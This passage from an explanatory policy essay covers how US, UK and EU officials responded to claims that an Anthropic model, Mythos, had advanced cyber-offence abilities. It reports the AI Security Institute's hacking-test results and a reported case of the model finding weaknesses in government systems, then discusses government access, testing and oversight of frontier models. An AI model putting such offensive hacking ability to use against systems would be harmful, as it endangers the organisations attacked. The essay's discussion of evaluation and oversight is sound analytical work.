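| 2 June | President Trump | Ordered classified tests and a voluntary scheme for early government access |
| 12 June | US government | Ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two newer models |
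| 30 June | US Commerce Department | Ended that suspension |
| 7 July | European Commission | Published a plan for testing models and gaining access to them |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the bank chiefs on the day of Anthropic's announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had not yet published its results. But many of the bankers were already in Washington, and the officials only wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems. The warning took so little effort that it would have been sensible even if Anthropic's claim was probably exaggerated.

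The British ministers had better evidence. Their open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), cited the AI Security Institute's finding that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". The institute reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 16 for the next best model.

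The letter asked companies to discuss security at board level, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for a free warning service. This advice was suitable because the institute had shown only that the model could attack small and weakly defended systems. The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* noted that the advice was mostly old. It is worth following whether or not the attacker uses AI.

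But the ministers did not mention how weakly defended the test systems were. They also wrote that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, without saying which measure was doubling. The European Commission's plan describes the institute's research more precisely, as an estimate of how long a task models can complete without help in controlled cybersecurity tests. In this case a government, rather than a company, turned a task result into a general claim.

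Financial officials were no more specific. On 22 April, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026), a group convened by the Bank of England said the industry was "prepared" for the new models. Three weeks later, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority warned that leading models were already better at hacking than a skilled person, as well as faster and cheaper. Both statements could be true, but a bank's customers would learn more from the results of a test of the bank's own defences.

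In the United States, the order that Trump signed in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, let developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners received them. The order states that nothing in the section on early access authorises compulsory licensing of new models. Axios reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, had pushed for this language. The order also set up a government process for measuring what models could do, so that officials would depend less on companies' claims.

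Ten days later the government went much further and told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successors to Mythos Preview. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The government did not publish the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). It withdrew the directive after 18 days.

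Alarm about the models' abilities was at least part of the reason. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) links the directive to those abilities and reports that American security agencies said Mythos had found exploitable weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems within hours. If so, officials had their own evidence and weren't relying only on Anthropic's word. But outsiders can't judge whether that evidence justified cutting off every foreign customer, or what changed by the end of the month. Such a disruptive measure needed a stronger public explanation than a letter about passwords and updates.

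The cut-off had a different effect in Europe, where it increased the fear of falling behind. In *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models is yet another* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026), liberal members of the European Parliament responded by calling for faster investment in research and computing. EU officials had already lobbied Anthropic for access to Mythos and obtained a restricted form of it for the EU's cybersecurity agency. Companies usually lobby regulators, but Anthropic's claim had made regulators want its model for themselves. A regulator that has to ask a company for access may find it harder to be strict with that company.

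The Commission's July plan tried to reduce this dependence. It promised a European model evaluation centre in 2027 and guidance on how developers should grant access, including what to do if a foreign government withdraws it. The guidance would create no new obligations for developers, and The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that no new legislation would accompany the plan.

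The Commission's strongest powers come from the AI Act of 2024, so the Mythos announcement cannot have caused them. The Commission can demand access to a model, fine its developer or have the model withdrawn from the market. Companies dispute whether the Act's rules apply before a model goes on sale. Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred evaluation by the British institute, which has no power to regulate them.
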